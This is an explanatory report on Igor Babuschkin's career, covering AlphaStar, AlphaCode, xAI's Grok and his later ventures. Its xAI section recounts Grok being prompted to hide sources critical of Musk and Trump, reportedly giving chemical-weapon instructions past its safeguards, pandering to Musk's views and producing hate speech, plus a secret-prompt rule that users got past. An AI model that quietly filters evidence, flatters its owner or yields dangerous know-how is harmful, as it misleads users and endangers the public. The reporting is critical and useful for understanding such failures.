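# Igor Babuschkin's departure from xAI and his views on AI safety

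## Babuschkin's career in AI before xAI

Igor Babuschkin is an AI engineer and researcher who worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, and at OpenAI before he co-founded xAI with Elon Musk in 2023. He left xAI in August 2025 to start an investment firm, Babuschkin Ventures, which planned to support AI safety research (work on preventing serious harm from AI systems) and startups in that field, according to Verdict's *Igor Babuschkin exits xAI to create AI safety investment company* (2025). The firm also planned to back agentic systems, which carry out many-step tasks with little supervision. His departure drew attention partly because a co-founder was leaving to work on safety, and partly because it came while critics were attacking xAI over its chatbot, Grok, as The Decoder noted in *A conversation with Max Tegmark inspired AI co-founder Igor Babuschkin shift*. There had been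 an earlier dispute in February 2025 over a change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. Other senior people, including xAI's head of legal, had also just left Musk's companies, according to Outlook Business' *Igor Babuschkin Quits Elon Musk’s xAI to Launch AI-Safety-Focused Venture Capital Firm*. Babuschkin has since founded River AI, which sells tools for training models that their users own.

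### From particle physics to DeepMind

Babuschkin started out in particle physics. His entry in the FIT FORTHEM research catalogue, *Igor Babuschkin*, lists nine papers from 2016 to 2018. All of them come from LHCb, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva that studies how particles containing heavy quarks decay. One paper describes a search for a type of pentaquark (a particle made of five quarks). Another describes a search for X(5568), a claimed exotic particle, which found no significant sign of it. Hundreds of LHCb members sign each paper, so it's hard to tell from these what he himself did.

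Babuschkin's subject was particle physics, but his university is less clear. *Test of lepton universality with B0 → K*0ℓ+ℓ− decays* (May 2017), which checks whether electrons and muons behave alike in one rare decay, lists him as an author affiliated with the University of Manchester. He probably also studied or worked at TU Dortmund, a German university with its own LHCb group, because Outlook Business credits its photograph of him to the university, but that doesn't establish a degree.

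Babuschkin has said that he moved into AI because of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat top professionals at the board game Go. Around 2015 and 2016, he said in *Own Your AI Experience* (2026), DeepMind's results convinced him that the most exciting work of the next few years would be in AI, and he "found a way to switch fields". The venture capital firm General Catalyst published the interview to celebrate River AI's funding round, so the setting was friendly, but there is little reason to doubt him on this.

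At DeepMind he worked on generative models, which produce new data resembling what they trained on, and on WaveNet, which turns text into speech by generating the sound wave piece by piece. The UCSD CSE Alumni Magazine describes WaveNet as the speech generation that Google Assistant uses. It is unclear how much of WaveNet was Babuschkin's work, since the interview mentions it only in passing. He then moved to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the outcomes of its actions, and this led to the project he is best known for as a researcher.

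### AlphaStar

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2019) is the full technical account of AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the computer war game StarCraft II. Each player gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the opponent's buildings, in real time and without a full view of what the opponent is doing. A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions, and AlphaStar had roughly $10^{26}$ possible choices at every step.

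Plain reinforcement learning makes almost no progress in a game like this. The true reward is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and it comes only at the end. Suppose a system has learned to fight decently with ground troops. Aircraft might eventually be stronger, but its first clumsy attempts to use them will lose, so training pushes it back towards ground troops. It is very unlikely to find by chance the thousands of steps needed to use aircraft well.

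The team therefore began with imitation. They trained a neural network on 971,000 games by players in the top 22% to predict the player's next action from everything visible up to that point. The network usually also received a summary of the player's strategy, such as the first twenty buildings and units, so that the team could later steer it towards a particular strategy. They then trained it further on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. Before any reinforcement learning, the network ranked above 84% of human players.

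The agents continued to use human data during reinforcement learning. Each agent received a penalty when its action probabilities drifted away from the imitator's, and it sometimes earned extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human game. In a smaller test version, the agent with all of these aids reached 1,540 on the Elo scale (the measure of playing strength used in chess). Without any human data it reached only 149, well below the 418 scored by the game's own "very easy" computer opponent.

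The other difficulty is that StarCraft strategies behave a bit like rock, paper, scissors, in that A can beat B and B can beat C, while C beats A. An agent that trains only against its current self may cycle through strategies indefinitely, forgetting how to beat old ones as it learns to beat new ones. When Vinyals and colleagues measured this forgetting, they found that pure self-play produced a strong agent, but its win rate against whichever past version was hardest for it to beat averaged only 46%. Adding games against past versions raised that average to 71%.

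Their full solution was a league, a growing population of frozen copies of agents from earlier in training. The main agents, which were the ones meant to face humans, spent 35% of their games on self-play and 50% against past members of the league. The remainder went mostly to opponents they had forgotten how to beat. When agent $A$ drew a frozen opponent from the league, the chance of getting opponent $B$ was

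$$P(B) = \frac{f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_{C} f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } C])}, \qquad f(x) = (1-x)^p$$

where the sum runs over all the candidates and $p$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the draw favours hard opponents. Take $p = 2$. An opponent that $A$ beats nine times in ten gets a weight of 0.01, an evenly matched one gets 0.25, and so the second turns up 25 times as often. An opponent that $A$ always beats never turns up. The effect is that an agent can't hide one terrible matchup behind a good average.

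The league also contained exploiters, which were trained to find the main agents' weaknesses. A main exploiter trained only against the main agents. It didn't have to be good at StarCraft in general, as long as it found a trick they couldn't counter. Once it was beating all three of them in more than 70% of games, or had run out of time, a frozen copy joined the league and the exploiter restarted from the original imitator to look for another weakness. The main agents then had to learn to counter the trick. League exploiters looked for strategies that no agent in the whole population could beat. In the small-scale tests, main agents trained among themselves scored 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised their score to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

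Training took a lot of computing power. The twelve agents in training were three main agents (one for each of the game's three "races", which have different units and buildings), three main exploiters and six league exploiters. Each trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's third-generation TPUs, chips designed for neural networks, for a total of 384 TPUs. Each agent played 16,000 matches at a time. By the end, the league had produced almost 900 distinct players.

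A computer can win at StarCraft by clicking faster than any person, and earlier bots had made tens of thousands of actions per minute. DeepMind capped AlphaStar at 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds. AlphaStar saw the map through a camera window, much as a human does, and took about 110 milliseconds to act on what it saw. These rules came after a preliminary version, with looser limits on its actions and no restricted camera, won all ten games of two series against professional players in December 2018. A prototype that did use the camera then lost a follow-up game. Dario Wünsch, one of the two professionals, advised the team on the later rules and said the result felt "very fair". He was also an author of the paper, so his judgment isn't fully independent, but the tests give it some support because removing the cap on actions made the trained agent slightly worse.

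AlphaStar then played under anonymous accounts on Battle.net, the game's public matchmaking service, against people who had agreed to take part in the experiment. It reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races, and ranked above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) presented this as the first time an AI had reached the top league of a popular esport "without any game restrictions". That is nearly right, but AlphaStar played on four of the seven maps then in use, because the publisher had changed the selection a few weeks earlier and the team chose not to retrain. Human players could also narrow their choice to four. A bigger limitation is that the final version played only 30 games with each race, against opponents who didn't know what they were facing. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledged that these conditions don't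 directly measure how well AlphaStar would perform against people who played it repeatedly and looked for its weaknesses.

Babuschkin is second of the 42 authors, one of 20 whom the paper lists as equal contributors, and one of the six who wrote the text. Oriol Vinyals and David Silver led the team.

### AlphaCode and the move to OpenAI

His next major DeepMind project applied language models to programming contests. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that reads a contest problem in ordinary English and writes a complete program to solve it. Contest problems come with a few worked examples, but the judges keep the real tests hidden. AlphaCode wrote a huge number of candidate programs, discarded those that failed the examples, grouped the rest by how they behaved, and submitted at most ten. Its model had trained on 715 gigabytes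 of public code and then on past contest problems.

In simulated entries to ten recent contests on Codeforces, a popular programming competition site, AlphaCode placed on average within the top 54.3% of entrants, about level with the median competitor. It solved 34.2% of a separate set of problems that it hadn't seen in training, while earlier systems had solved between 1% and 5% of problems in existing test sets. Both AlphaStar and AlphaCode are now outdated. By late 2026, AI models were writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and could often complete, on their own, software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or longer.

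In 2026 Babuschkin called AlphaCode his "brainchild", but he is fourteenth of the paper's 26 authors, after thirteen joint first authors. The paper credits him with work on "initial prototypes of code generation models" and with contributions to infrastructure tools. It also credits Yujia Li, David Choi and Junyoung Chung with initial prototypes, lists Li as project lead, and names Vinyals as an early advocate of the whole idea. AlphaCode had more than one originator, but Babuschkin's description can be reconciled with the paper, since someone who helps to start a project and leaves before the big experiments would probably appear about that far down the author list.

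According to a footnote to his entry in that paper, Babuschkin did the work at DeepMind and was "now at OpenAI", so he had left DeepMind for OpenAI by then. He was at DeepMind when the AlphaStar paper came out in October 2019, and he is also credited on Haiku, a DeepMind software library for building neural networks, from 2020. He had moved to OpenAI by early 2022, about a year before xAI began. The month he moved and how long he stayed are unknown.

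In an interview with General Catalyst, Babuschkin said the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 persuaded him that OpenAI was onto something with its "scaling philosophy", the bet that larger models trained on more data would keep improving. After joining OpenAI, he "helped on some large training runs". He was also interested in getting large models to reason, which they did poorly at the time. His account makes more sense than General Catalyst's introduction, which says he worked at OpenAI in "the GPT-2 and GPT-3 scaling era". If that means he helped build both models, it fits badly with the dates, because GPT-2 came out in early 2019, when he was at DeepMind working on AlphaStar.

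By 2023, Babuschkin had spent more than five years training systems that were among the most capable of their kind. That gives him authority on how such systems come to work and how their abilities can jump. But it isn't a record of AI safety research, and neither of his two main DeepMind papers is a safety paper. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what the people it serves, or people in general, want. It hardly comes up with AlphaStar, because the only goal was to win and the game itself keeps score. The exploiters resemble a kind of safety testing in which one system looks for another's failures, but their purpose was to make AlphaStar stronger.

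AlphaCode comes closer, though only in its discussion of wider effects, where Li and colleagues warned that better coding tools could help people write malware. They also gave two sentences to the possibility that systems able to write code might repeatedly improve themselves, "rapidly leading to more and more advanced systems". This is one of the standard ways researchers imagine superintelligence arising, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Babuschkin co-wrote the paper with 25 other people, and it doesn't record who wrote the warning about self-improvement.

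## His engineering work at xAI and the February 2025 Grok prompt change

Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023 and announced it that July, with eleven co-founders and Babuschkin as chief engineer. The company said its mission was to "understand the true nature of the universe". It also had a safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety warns that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, according to *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (Metz and McBride, 2023). Four months before the announcement, Musk had signed an open letter calling for a pause in training powerful models. Reid Hoffman, who had co-founded a competing AI company, said he looked "a little bit askance" at someone signing that letter while speeding up his own effort.

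### What Musk and Babuschkin said at the launch

In a live audio discussion on Twitter on 14 July, Musk explained why he thought xAI's approach was safe. He argued that a superintelligence whose main goal was to understand the universe would keep humanity around, because a universe with people is more interesting than one without. He said he loves Mars but finds it much duller than an Earth with humans on it. He preferred truth to morality as a training target because someone can invert programmed values but not physics. He also thought it very dangerous to teach an AI to lie. His example was HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which turns on its crew after being ordered to hide the purpose of their mission.

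The argument from curiosity is weak. Biologists find mice interesting, yet often harm them in experiments. The argument also assumes that xAI could reliably train a system to care about truth, which is itself an alignment problem. A system that knows the truth can still lie, and needs that knowledge to lie well. Musk's warning against training an AI to deceive is much easier to defend, and it became awkward for xAI in February 2025.

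Musk also called for regulation and said that delaying human-level AI by six or twelve months would be worth it if that made it safe. He was building it anyway because he believed it was coming with or without him, and he would rather take part than watch.

Babuschkin spoke next and didn't mention safety. In the machine transcript on Readwise, a service for saving and annotating texts, he described his career, including work at OpenAI on GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. He hoped the new technology could make "a dent in our understanding of the universe". Another co-founder, Kyle Kosic, said in his introduction that the biggest danger of AI was that a couple of companies would monopolise it, and that competition was the remedy.

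One later remark is clearly Babuschkin's, because two other speakers referred back to it and named him. He said that in his experience, the amount of computing power per person was a very good predictor of whether a project would succeed, so xAI wanted a small, expert team with a lot of computing power. The transcript doesn't identify most of the other speakers, including one who compared AI to rockets, which engineers can't make safe without understanding how they work. That speaker could have been Babuschkin or almost any of his colleagues. A summary that xAI reportedly posted afterwards, reproduced in a forum thread called *Elon Musk Announces xAI*, attributes all its points about safety to Musk. Even if Babuschkin said nothing about safety, that wouldn't mean much, because Musk had asked the team to talk about their backgrounds and what they wanted to do.

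### Grok and the Colossus computer

In the post announcing his departure, Babuschkin wrote that he first built many of the tools xAI used to launch and manage training jobs, and later oversaw engineering across infrastructure, product and applied AI. Such tools assign thousands of chips to a single training run, save its progress at intervals and restart it when hardware fails. They are very important to xAI because its plan depends on very large runs.

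xAI released its first Grok model in November 2023, Grok-2 in August 2024, Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 in July 2025, all while Babuschkin was there. It's hard to say how much of any one model was his. DeepMind's papers on AlphaStar and AlphaCode set out who had done what, but for Grok there is mainly his own description and some general praise. When he left, Musk replied "We wouldn't be here without you", as SiliconANGLE's *Igor Babuschkin, co-founder of Elon Musk’s xAI, is leaving the company* (2025) reported. That confirms that he was important to the company without confirming any particular contribution.

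Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called the speed at which xAI had got near the state of the art "unprecedented". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Grok Grok*, put the cost of Grok 3 at about ten times that of the next biggest training run, and concluded that xAI was making up for less expertise with brute force. If he was right, xAI's main advantage was its ability to build and run enormous computers, which was Babuschkin's side of the company.

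The biggest of those computers was Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee. It began with 100,000 Nvidia chips, and xAI built it in 122 days (rounded to 120 in Babuschkin's farewell post). As the deadline approached, the machines had trouble communicating. Training at this scale divides the work on one model among thousands of machines that constantly exchange results, so a fault in their connections can stall the whole run. For speed, each machine reads and writes the others' memory directly, without going through their main processors. Babuschkin's team traced the fault to a wrong setting in the BIOS, the low-level software that configures a machine's hardware when it starts up. This is Babuschkin's own account, but it is believable because BIOS settings can interfere with direct transfers of this kind.

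Colossus needed about 150 megawatts at its peak. While xAI was still working out its power supply with the city, it brought in portable natural gas generators. Environmental groups objected that the generators polluted the air and that xAI was running them illegally without the necessary permits. Volunteers who flew over the site with thermal cameras found at least 33 of them giving off heat. xAI said the generators were temporary and complied with all applicable laws. The county health department granted an air permit in July 2025, a month before Babuschkin left. Babuschkin hasn't described working on the power supply, so the dispute is better evidence of xAI's priorities than of his.

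### The February 2025 prompt change

Grok 3 came out on 17 February 2025. Within days, it was naming Donald Trump, and in some versions Musk as well, when users asked who deserved the death penalty. Babuschkin called this a "really terrible and bad failure" and said that xAI had patched it, according to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025). The patch was a line in the system prompt telling Grok not to comment on such questions. Mowshowitz found that it worked on the exact question that had gone viral but failed on slight variations.

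Grok had also been calling Musk the biggest spreader of misinformation on X. Al-Sibai reported for Futurism that over the weekend of 22 and 23 February, a user asked about this and demanded to see the chatbot's instructions. The instructions included a new line telling Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation."

Grok 3 could search the web and posts on X, then reason about what it found. Under the new instruction, it could still answer the question, but without the most relevant sources. That is worse than a refusal, because a user who gets a refusal knows that something is missing. It is also close to what Musk had warned about with HAL. The change didn't work very well. Grok still called Musk a "notable contender", according to the Business Insider report quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Grok Briefly Censored Criticism of Musk and Trump* (2025).

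Babuschkin responded on X that Sunday. He confirmed that the instruction was real and said an employee had added it, thinking it would help, without asking anyone for confirmation. He called the change "obviously not in line with our values" and said xAI had reversed it as soon as users pointed it out. He also said Musk "was not involved at any point". In a separate post, he said the employee had come from OpenAI and "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and he wished they had talked to him first.

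He also argued that the episode supported xAI's policy of leaving its prompts visible. "If you ask me, the system is working as it should," he wrote. He had a point, since outsiders had caught a bad change that the company had missed. But The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) noted that the prompt also contained an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin said this line stopped Grok from bringing up its instructions when nobody had asked. Mowshowitz partly accepted this, though he pointed out that xAI could have told Grok to reveal them only on request. Babuschkin's explanation is plausible, because Grok revealed its prompt quite easily and xAI did little to prevent it.

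His remarks about the employee drew criticism. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked whether people could change Grok's system prompt without review. Javi Soto, an engineer at OpenAI, accused management of "throwing an employee under the bus", according to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*. Soto was hardly neutral, since he worked for a competitor and had turned down a recruiting approach from xAI, but De Kraker's question was a good one. Mowshowitz gave xAI credit for admitting the change and reversing it quickly, but argued that blaming a newcomer's grasp of the culture made things worse for xAI, because it meant the company would let someone who didn't yet understand its culture change the prompt alone.

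It isn't clear whether anyone reviewed the change. Babuschkin said the employee asked nobody, which suggests that no one did. But The Decoder reported that the line had gone unnoticed in a review before a larger update went live. If so, the fault lay less with one employee than with the review process, which was part of the engineering work Babuschkin ran.

A system prompt is ordinary text, so changing it can affect every user at once without any retraining. Software companies usually have a second engineer approve each change before it goes live. Here that engineer would have seen an added line naming Musk, the company's owner, and the president he supported, in a product Musk advertised as "maximally truth-seeking". A careful reviewer would very likely have noticed it. An automated test could also have caught the change by asking Grok the same questions before and after it and flagging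 any answers that differed.

However, review prevents a change only if the reviewer objects to it. Mowshowitz suspected that the employee had absorbed the culture and guessed what Musk would want, or that someone senior had demanded an immediate fix. He inferred this from Musk's management style, without direct evidence. In April, The Decoder found that Grok 2 and Grok 3 had stopped naming Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation, even when the question was rephrased, and took this as a sign of deliberate adjustment. The change may have been deliberate, but a chatbot can also defensibly answer that such a question has no clear answer.

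Grok 3 had a more serious safety problem in the same week. Linus Ekenstam, a software entrepreneur, said it had given him hundreds of pages of instructions for making chemical weapons, including lists of suppliers. xAI added safeguards, but Ekenstam said users could still partly get around them. Mowshowitz described Grok explaining how to make nuclear weapons covertly once it was treating the user as Musk. It is unknown whether any of these instructions would have worked. xAI had also released the model without a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a system's tests and risks, and Mowshowitz wrote that on safety "we are totally in the dark". These problems are stronger evidence about xAI's approach to safety than the misinformation prompt, which mainly damaged trust in Grok's political answers.

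### The May and July 2025 failures

In May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions with comments about the conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt and fixed it within hours, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk. The company said someone had bypassed its review process for prompt changes, and it promised further checks. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* placed this and the February incident in a longer series of questions about political meddling with the chatbot.

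xAI changed the prompt again in early July, telling Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in replies on X. xAI ran experiments to find the cause and blamed three lines in the prompt. One told Grok that it wasn't afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The other two told it to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. Together, xAI said, they led Grok to go along with whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech.

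A second reviewer might well have approved the two lines about tone and engagement, which look harmless. To catch this failure before release, xAI would have needed to test the new prompt on hostile threads, much as it did afterwards.

The July failure also weakened Babuschkin's argument from February that open prompts keep the company honest. xAI had by then started publishing its prompts online, but the software developer Simon Willison found that the line about political correctness appeared nowhere in the published history. Willison (2025) attributed this to an inadequate manual updating process and recommended automating it. He also noted that Babuschkin's post saying that xAI deliberately didn't protect its prompts had since disappeared from X. Grok 4, released the day after the MechaHitler posts, sometimes responded to requests for its opinion by searching for what Musk or xAI had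 said so that it could agree with them. Willison reported that xAI changed the prompt and published the change.

xAI's explanations don't name anyone responsible for the May or July failures, and Babuschkin's seniority alone doesn't make them his. February is different because he chose to answer for it in public. He confirmed an embarrassing change when he could have stayed silent, and he committed xAI to letting users see its instructions, both of which count in his favour. He also treated a failure of process as one employee's mistake. But he was speaking for his employer in the middle of a public row, and people in that position often defend decisions that they argued against in private. An engineer who pressed for more testing and lost would look much the same from outside as one who never raised it. It would help to know whether he tightened the review of prompt changes after February.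 By May xAI had a review process that someone could get round, but it has never said who designed it or when.

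## Why he said he left xAI, and the fund he announced

Babuschkin announced his departure from xAI on 13 August 2025 in a long post on X, where he wrote warmly about Musk, the team and their work together. When he left, he did not say whether he had ever argued inside the company for more testing. The post is the main evidence for why he left, though readers can easily infer more from it than he wrote.

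### The farewell post

Babuschkin began by recalling his first meeting with Musk, when they talked for hours and agreed that "a new AI company with a different kind of mission was needed". By early 2023 he believed researchers were close to knowing how to build superintelligence, and he wondered how to make sure people used it for good. Musk had been warning about powerful AI for years. Babuschkin wrote that the two had a "shared vision of AI used to benefit humanity" and recruited engineers who felt the same way.

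When Babuschkin announced a fund for safety research, he wrote that concern about powerful AI was one of the reasons for starting xAI. He hadn't mentioned this concern when he introduced himself at xAI's launch. The two accounts could both be true, but it was natural for him to emphasize that motive while announcing the fund.

His other motive was physics. Particle physicists needed larger and larger colliders and were making fewer discoveries with them, and he had come to wonder whether superintelligence would be a better way to understand the universe. So he wanted superintelligence to exist, but he worried about how people would use it. Later in the post, he also worried about whether it would be safe.

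Babuschkin spent much of the post thanking people. He praised the staff for how fast they had built leading models, and recalled working late into the night with Musk to get the Colossus computer running. He said Musk had taught him to dig into technical problems himself and to work with extreme urgency. Praising urgency is odd in a post that announces a safety fund, because xAI had released Grok 3 without publishing an account of its safety tests. He may have seen no conflict, since many engineers who worry about AI also think careful people should help build it, which was roughly Musk's reason for starting xAI.

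In explaining what he would do next, Babuschkin described a recent dinner with Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and a founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. Tegmark showed him a photo of his two young sons and asked how people could build AI safely so that their children would flourish. Babuschkin wrote that the question moved him deeply. He also wrote that his own parents had emigrated after the collapse of the Soviet Union to give their children a better life.

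The post contains one short argument about safety. Babuschkin wrote that he had seen from AlphaStar how powerful reinforcement learning becomes at large scale. The leading models were now becoming more agentic, taking on longer and more varied tasks. This would make them more powerful, so it would be critical to study AI safety and make progress on it.

He didn't explain why powerful systems would be dangerous. A common explanation is that a system trained like this may get the rewarded result in a way nobody intended. AlphaStar could do little harm that way because it could only play StarCraft. An agent with access to email, money or a company's computers has far more ways to reach its goal, and a person may check only a few steps of a task that has several hundred. It isn't clear whether Babuschkin had this in mind. He didn't say whether he was more worried about systems that pursue the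 wrong goals, people who misuse them, or companies that release them too early, which call for quite different research.

Tegmark had helped lead the 2023 call for a pause in training powerful models. Babuschkin took up Tegmark's question about children but didn't suggest that anyone slow down. He finished with "The singularity is near, but humanity's future is bright!" The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI starts to improve so quickly that nobody can predict what comes after.

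### Did he leave over safety?

SiliconANGLE reported that Babuschkin decided to leave after the dinner with Tegmark, but Babuschkin had written only that the dinner was recent. A chief engineer usually plans his exit over weeks or months, so he may have decided to leave before the dinner. In that case, the dinner would help explain the fund but not his departure. He described his next step as continuing his mission. Musk had signed the same call for a pause as Tegmark, so taking Tegmark seriously didn't put Babuschkin at odds with Musk.

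For two years he had built systems for training bigger models faster, and now he proposed to fund work on making such models safe. With his record, he could have launched an AI fund without mentioning safety, so putting it first is some evidence that he cared about it. It is weaker evidence that he left because of safety, since as chief engineer he had more influence over the safety of one leading model than a new fund was likely to have over any of them.

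That makes leaving over safety a strange choice, unless he had tried to use his influence and failed. The Decoder suggested something similar, writing that the timing pointed to possible internal tensions and ethical concerns, though it acknowledged that he had not made that link himself. Grok had praised Hitler five weeks before Babuschkin left, and more recently users had found that a new Grok feature would make nude videos of public figures. Linda Yaccarino, the chief executive of X, had resigned in July, and xAI's head of legal, Robert Keele, had left in early August, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Co-founder Babuschkin Departs To Launch AI Safety Investment Firm*.

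Some xAI staff objected to what they saw as Musk's lax approach to protecting users, according to a Financial Times report republished by The Irish Times (2025). The Financial Times spoke to more than a dozen current and former employees of Musk's companies. One person said that Musk loyalists were making safety decisions that worried people inside. The report also said that few people who leave criticise Musk, because they fear retribution. If so, Babuschkin's praise isn't strong evidence that he was content. But many others left happily to start companies or take a break, and the report doesn't connect Babuschkin with any dispute.

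Saeedy and Jin (2025) reported in *Executives at xAI clashed with Musk advisers before departing* that several executives left after clashing over management and money with Jared Birchall and John Hering, two advisers who ran the company from day to day. Executives felt that there was no formal chain of command, and some thought the company's financial projections were unrealistic. Musk's lawyer, Alex Spiro, denied any financial impropriety. Gizmodo's *What’s Driving the Turnover at Musk’s AI Startup?* pointed out that the story doesn't name the executives. A confused chain of command would probably have affected Babuschkin, who was in charge of engineering, but nobody has reported that he complained of one. Keele hinted at a disagreement when he left, writing of "daylight between our worldviews", but Babuschkin gave no such hint.

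Musk's friendly reply to the farewell post makes an open quarrel unlikely but doesn't rule out a private one, because both men had reasons to be polite. Babuschkin presumably still owned part of xAI and was about to invest in an industry where Musk has a lot of influence. Musk had already lost several executives that summer and had nothing to gain from a public fight with another.

People also often leave Musk's companies. Wayt's *The Risk of the Muskiverse's Steady Turnover* described Musk as so demanding that he regularly fires executives or makes them miserable enough to quit. Babuschkin was the third of xAI's eleven co-founders to leave, after Kyle Kosic, who went to OpenAI in mid-2024, and Christian Szegedy, who left in February 2025. Greg Yang left for health reasons in January 2026, and Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba left within about a day of each other that February. Nolan's *X-odus* (2026)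 said that high turnover is common in AI but was unusually high at xAI, and that the exact reasons were unclear.

Ba's exit shows that a friendly goodbye proves little about why someone left. Ba led xAI's research and its safety efforts. When he left, he thanked Musk and said he would stay close to the team "as a friend", but The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) reported that he resigned amid tensions over demands to improve the models' performance.

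Nine of the eleven co-founders had left by mid-March, according to Fortune (2026), and the last two, Manuel Kroiss and Ross Nordeen, had reportedly left by the end of the month. The Next Web argued that the departures went beyond ordinary startup attrition and that xAI's problems were organisational. The loss of every co-founder in less than two years supports that view. But seven of them left after SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI on 2 February 2026. Babuschkin had left the previous August, under different ownership, so their exits are weak evidence about why he left.

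Musk wrote in March that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations, as Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reported. Babuschkin had overseen much of the original engineering. Musk may have had complaints about that work in 2025 that he kept quiet. Or he may just have been reacting to the competition, because he admitted the same week that xAI's coding tools couldn't match those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

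Babuschkin most likely left because he wanted to start something of his own after two exhausting years and cared enough about safety to make it part of the plan. Outlook Business quoted him as leaving to "become a founder again", which would fit, but those words aren't in his farewell post and the article gives no source for them. He may well have disagreed with Musk about safety in private too, but the evidence for that is about other people at xAI and the timing of his departure.

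### Babuschkin Ventures

Babuschkin wrote in the post that his fund, Babuschkin Ventures, would support AI safety research and back startups building AI and agentic systems that "advance humanity and unlock the mysteries of our universe".

These are two different aims. A startup whose agents design experiments for drug companies would fit the second aim well without doing any safety research. It might even add to the problem the research is supposed to solve, since he had just argued that more capable agents make safety critical. He also set no safety conditions for the startups, such as a requirement to test their agents well.

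Press reports tended to make the venture sound more devoted to safety than what he had announced. Reuters described it as an investment firm focused on AI safety research, although the version of its story in Deccan Chronicle mentioned the startups further down. Outlook Business wrote of startups working on "safe, trustworthy systems". By the end of September, the Financial Times was calling the venture an AI safety research project.

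Researchers also tend to receive grants, which they don't pay back, while startups sell equity, a share of the company that earns the investor a profit if the company becomes more valuable. Suppose Babuschkin gave $100,000 to a university group that studies whether agents deceive their users, and paid another $100,000 for 1% of a startup that sells agents. If the startup grew to be worth $1 billion, his share would be worth $10 million (a bit less in practice, because later funding rounds would shrink his percentage). The grant would pay him nothing, whatever the researchers found. If they found that the startup's own agent deceived people, he could lose a lot of money on his shares.

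Equity investments can still help safety. An investor with a board seat can insist on testing, and some startups sell safety products, such as software that monitors agents for dangerous behaviour. But those startups depend on AI developers as customers, which gives them a reason not to publish findings that embarrass the developers. They are also unlikely to do research that nobody will pay for, such as theoretical work on alignment. Grants can pay for such research, though a funder can't use a share price to judge whether it is useful. Babuschkin didn't say how he would divide the money between research and startups, or whether he would support research through grants.

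As of December 2026, nearly sixteen months after the announcement, there seems to be no public record of what the fund has done. Its size and staff are unknown. Outlook Business wrote in August 2025 that people in the industry would be watching for its first partners and investments, but there appear to be no reports naming a partner, a company it has invested in or a safety group it has given money to.

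The fund may have been active anyway. Startups often name only the biggest investors in a funding round, so small investments may go unreported. An American fund that raises money from outsiders usually has to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission, but someone investing only his own money doesn't. Gifts are even harder to trace. A private foundation in the US has to list its grants publicly, but an individual donor doesn't, and most charities can keep their donors' names private. Babuschkin could have given a lot of money to safety research, or none, and outsiders might not know.

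Babuschkin may also have moved on to building another company. Stanciuc (2026), in *River AI raised $1.1bn to let companies train and keep their own*, reported in August 2026 that Babuschkin's new company, River AI, had raised $1.1bn four months after its incorporation. He was therefore building a company again within about eight months of leaving xAI, which would have left him much less time to choose startups or read research proposals.

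## River AI and his case that a user's own AI is a safe AI

Babuschkin incorporated River AI in Nevada on 20 April 2026 and launched it publicly on 10 June. In May, Forbes' *xAI Cofounder Igor Babuschkin In Talks To Raise Up To $1 Billion* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said he wanted to raise up to $1 billion at a valuation of up to $5 billion and was putting in up to $100 million of his own money. On 11 August, River announced that it had raised $1.1 billion over two rounds, according to SiliconANGLE's *Personalized AI startup River AI raises $1.1B from consortium backed by Nvidia* (2026). The investment firms General Catalyst and AMP PBC led the funding. Nvidia, AMD's investment arm, Temasek (Singapore's state investor) and the startup programme Y Combinator also invested. Nvidia and AMD make the chips that River's customers would train on, so they would gain if more companies trained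 their own models.

River disclosed no valuation and doesn't seem to have published revenue figures. Its AWS Marketplace page, *River AI*, where Amazon's cloud customers can buy the service, has no customer reviews yet.

### What River sells

River's first product, the River API, lets programmers fine-tune open-weight models, which means training them further for a specific task. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights, or trained parameters, of such models. With the API, programmers can generate answers from a model, change its weights, test the result and save a copy without managing the hardware. The service covers models with 35 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

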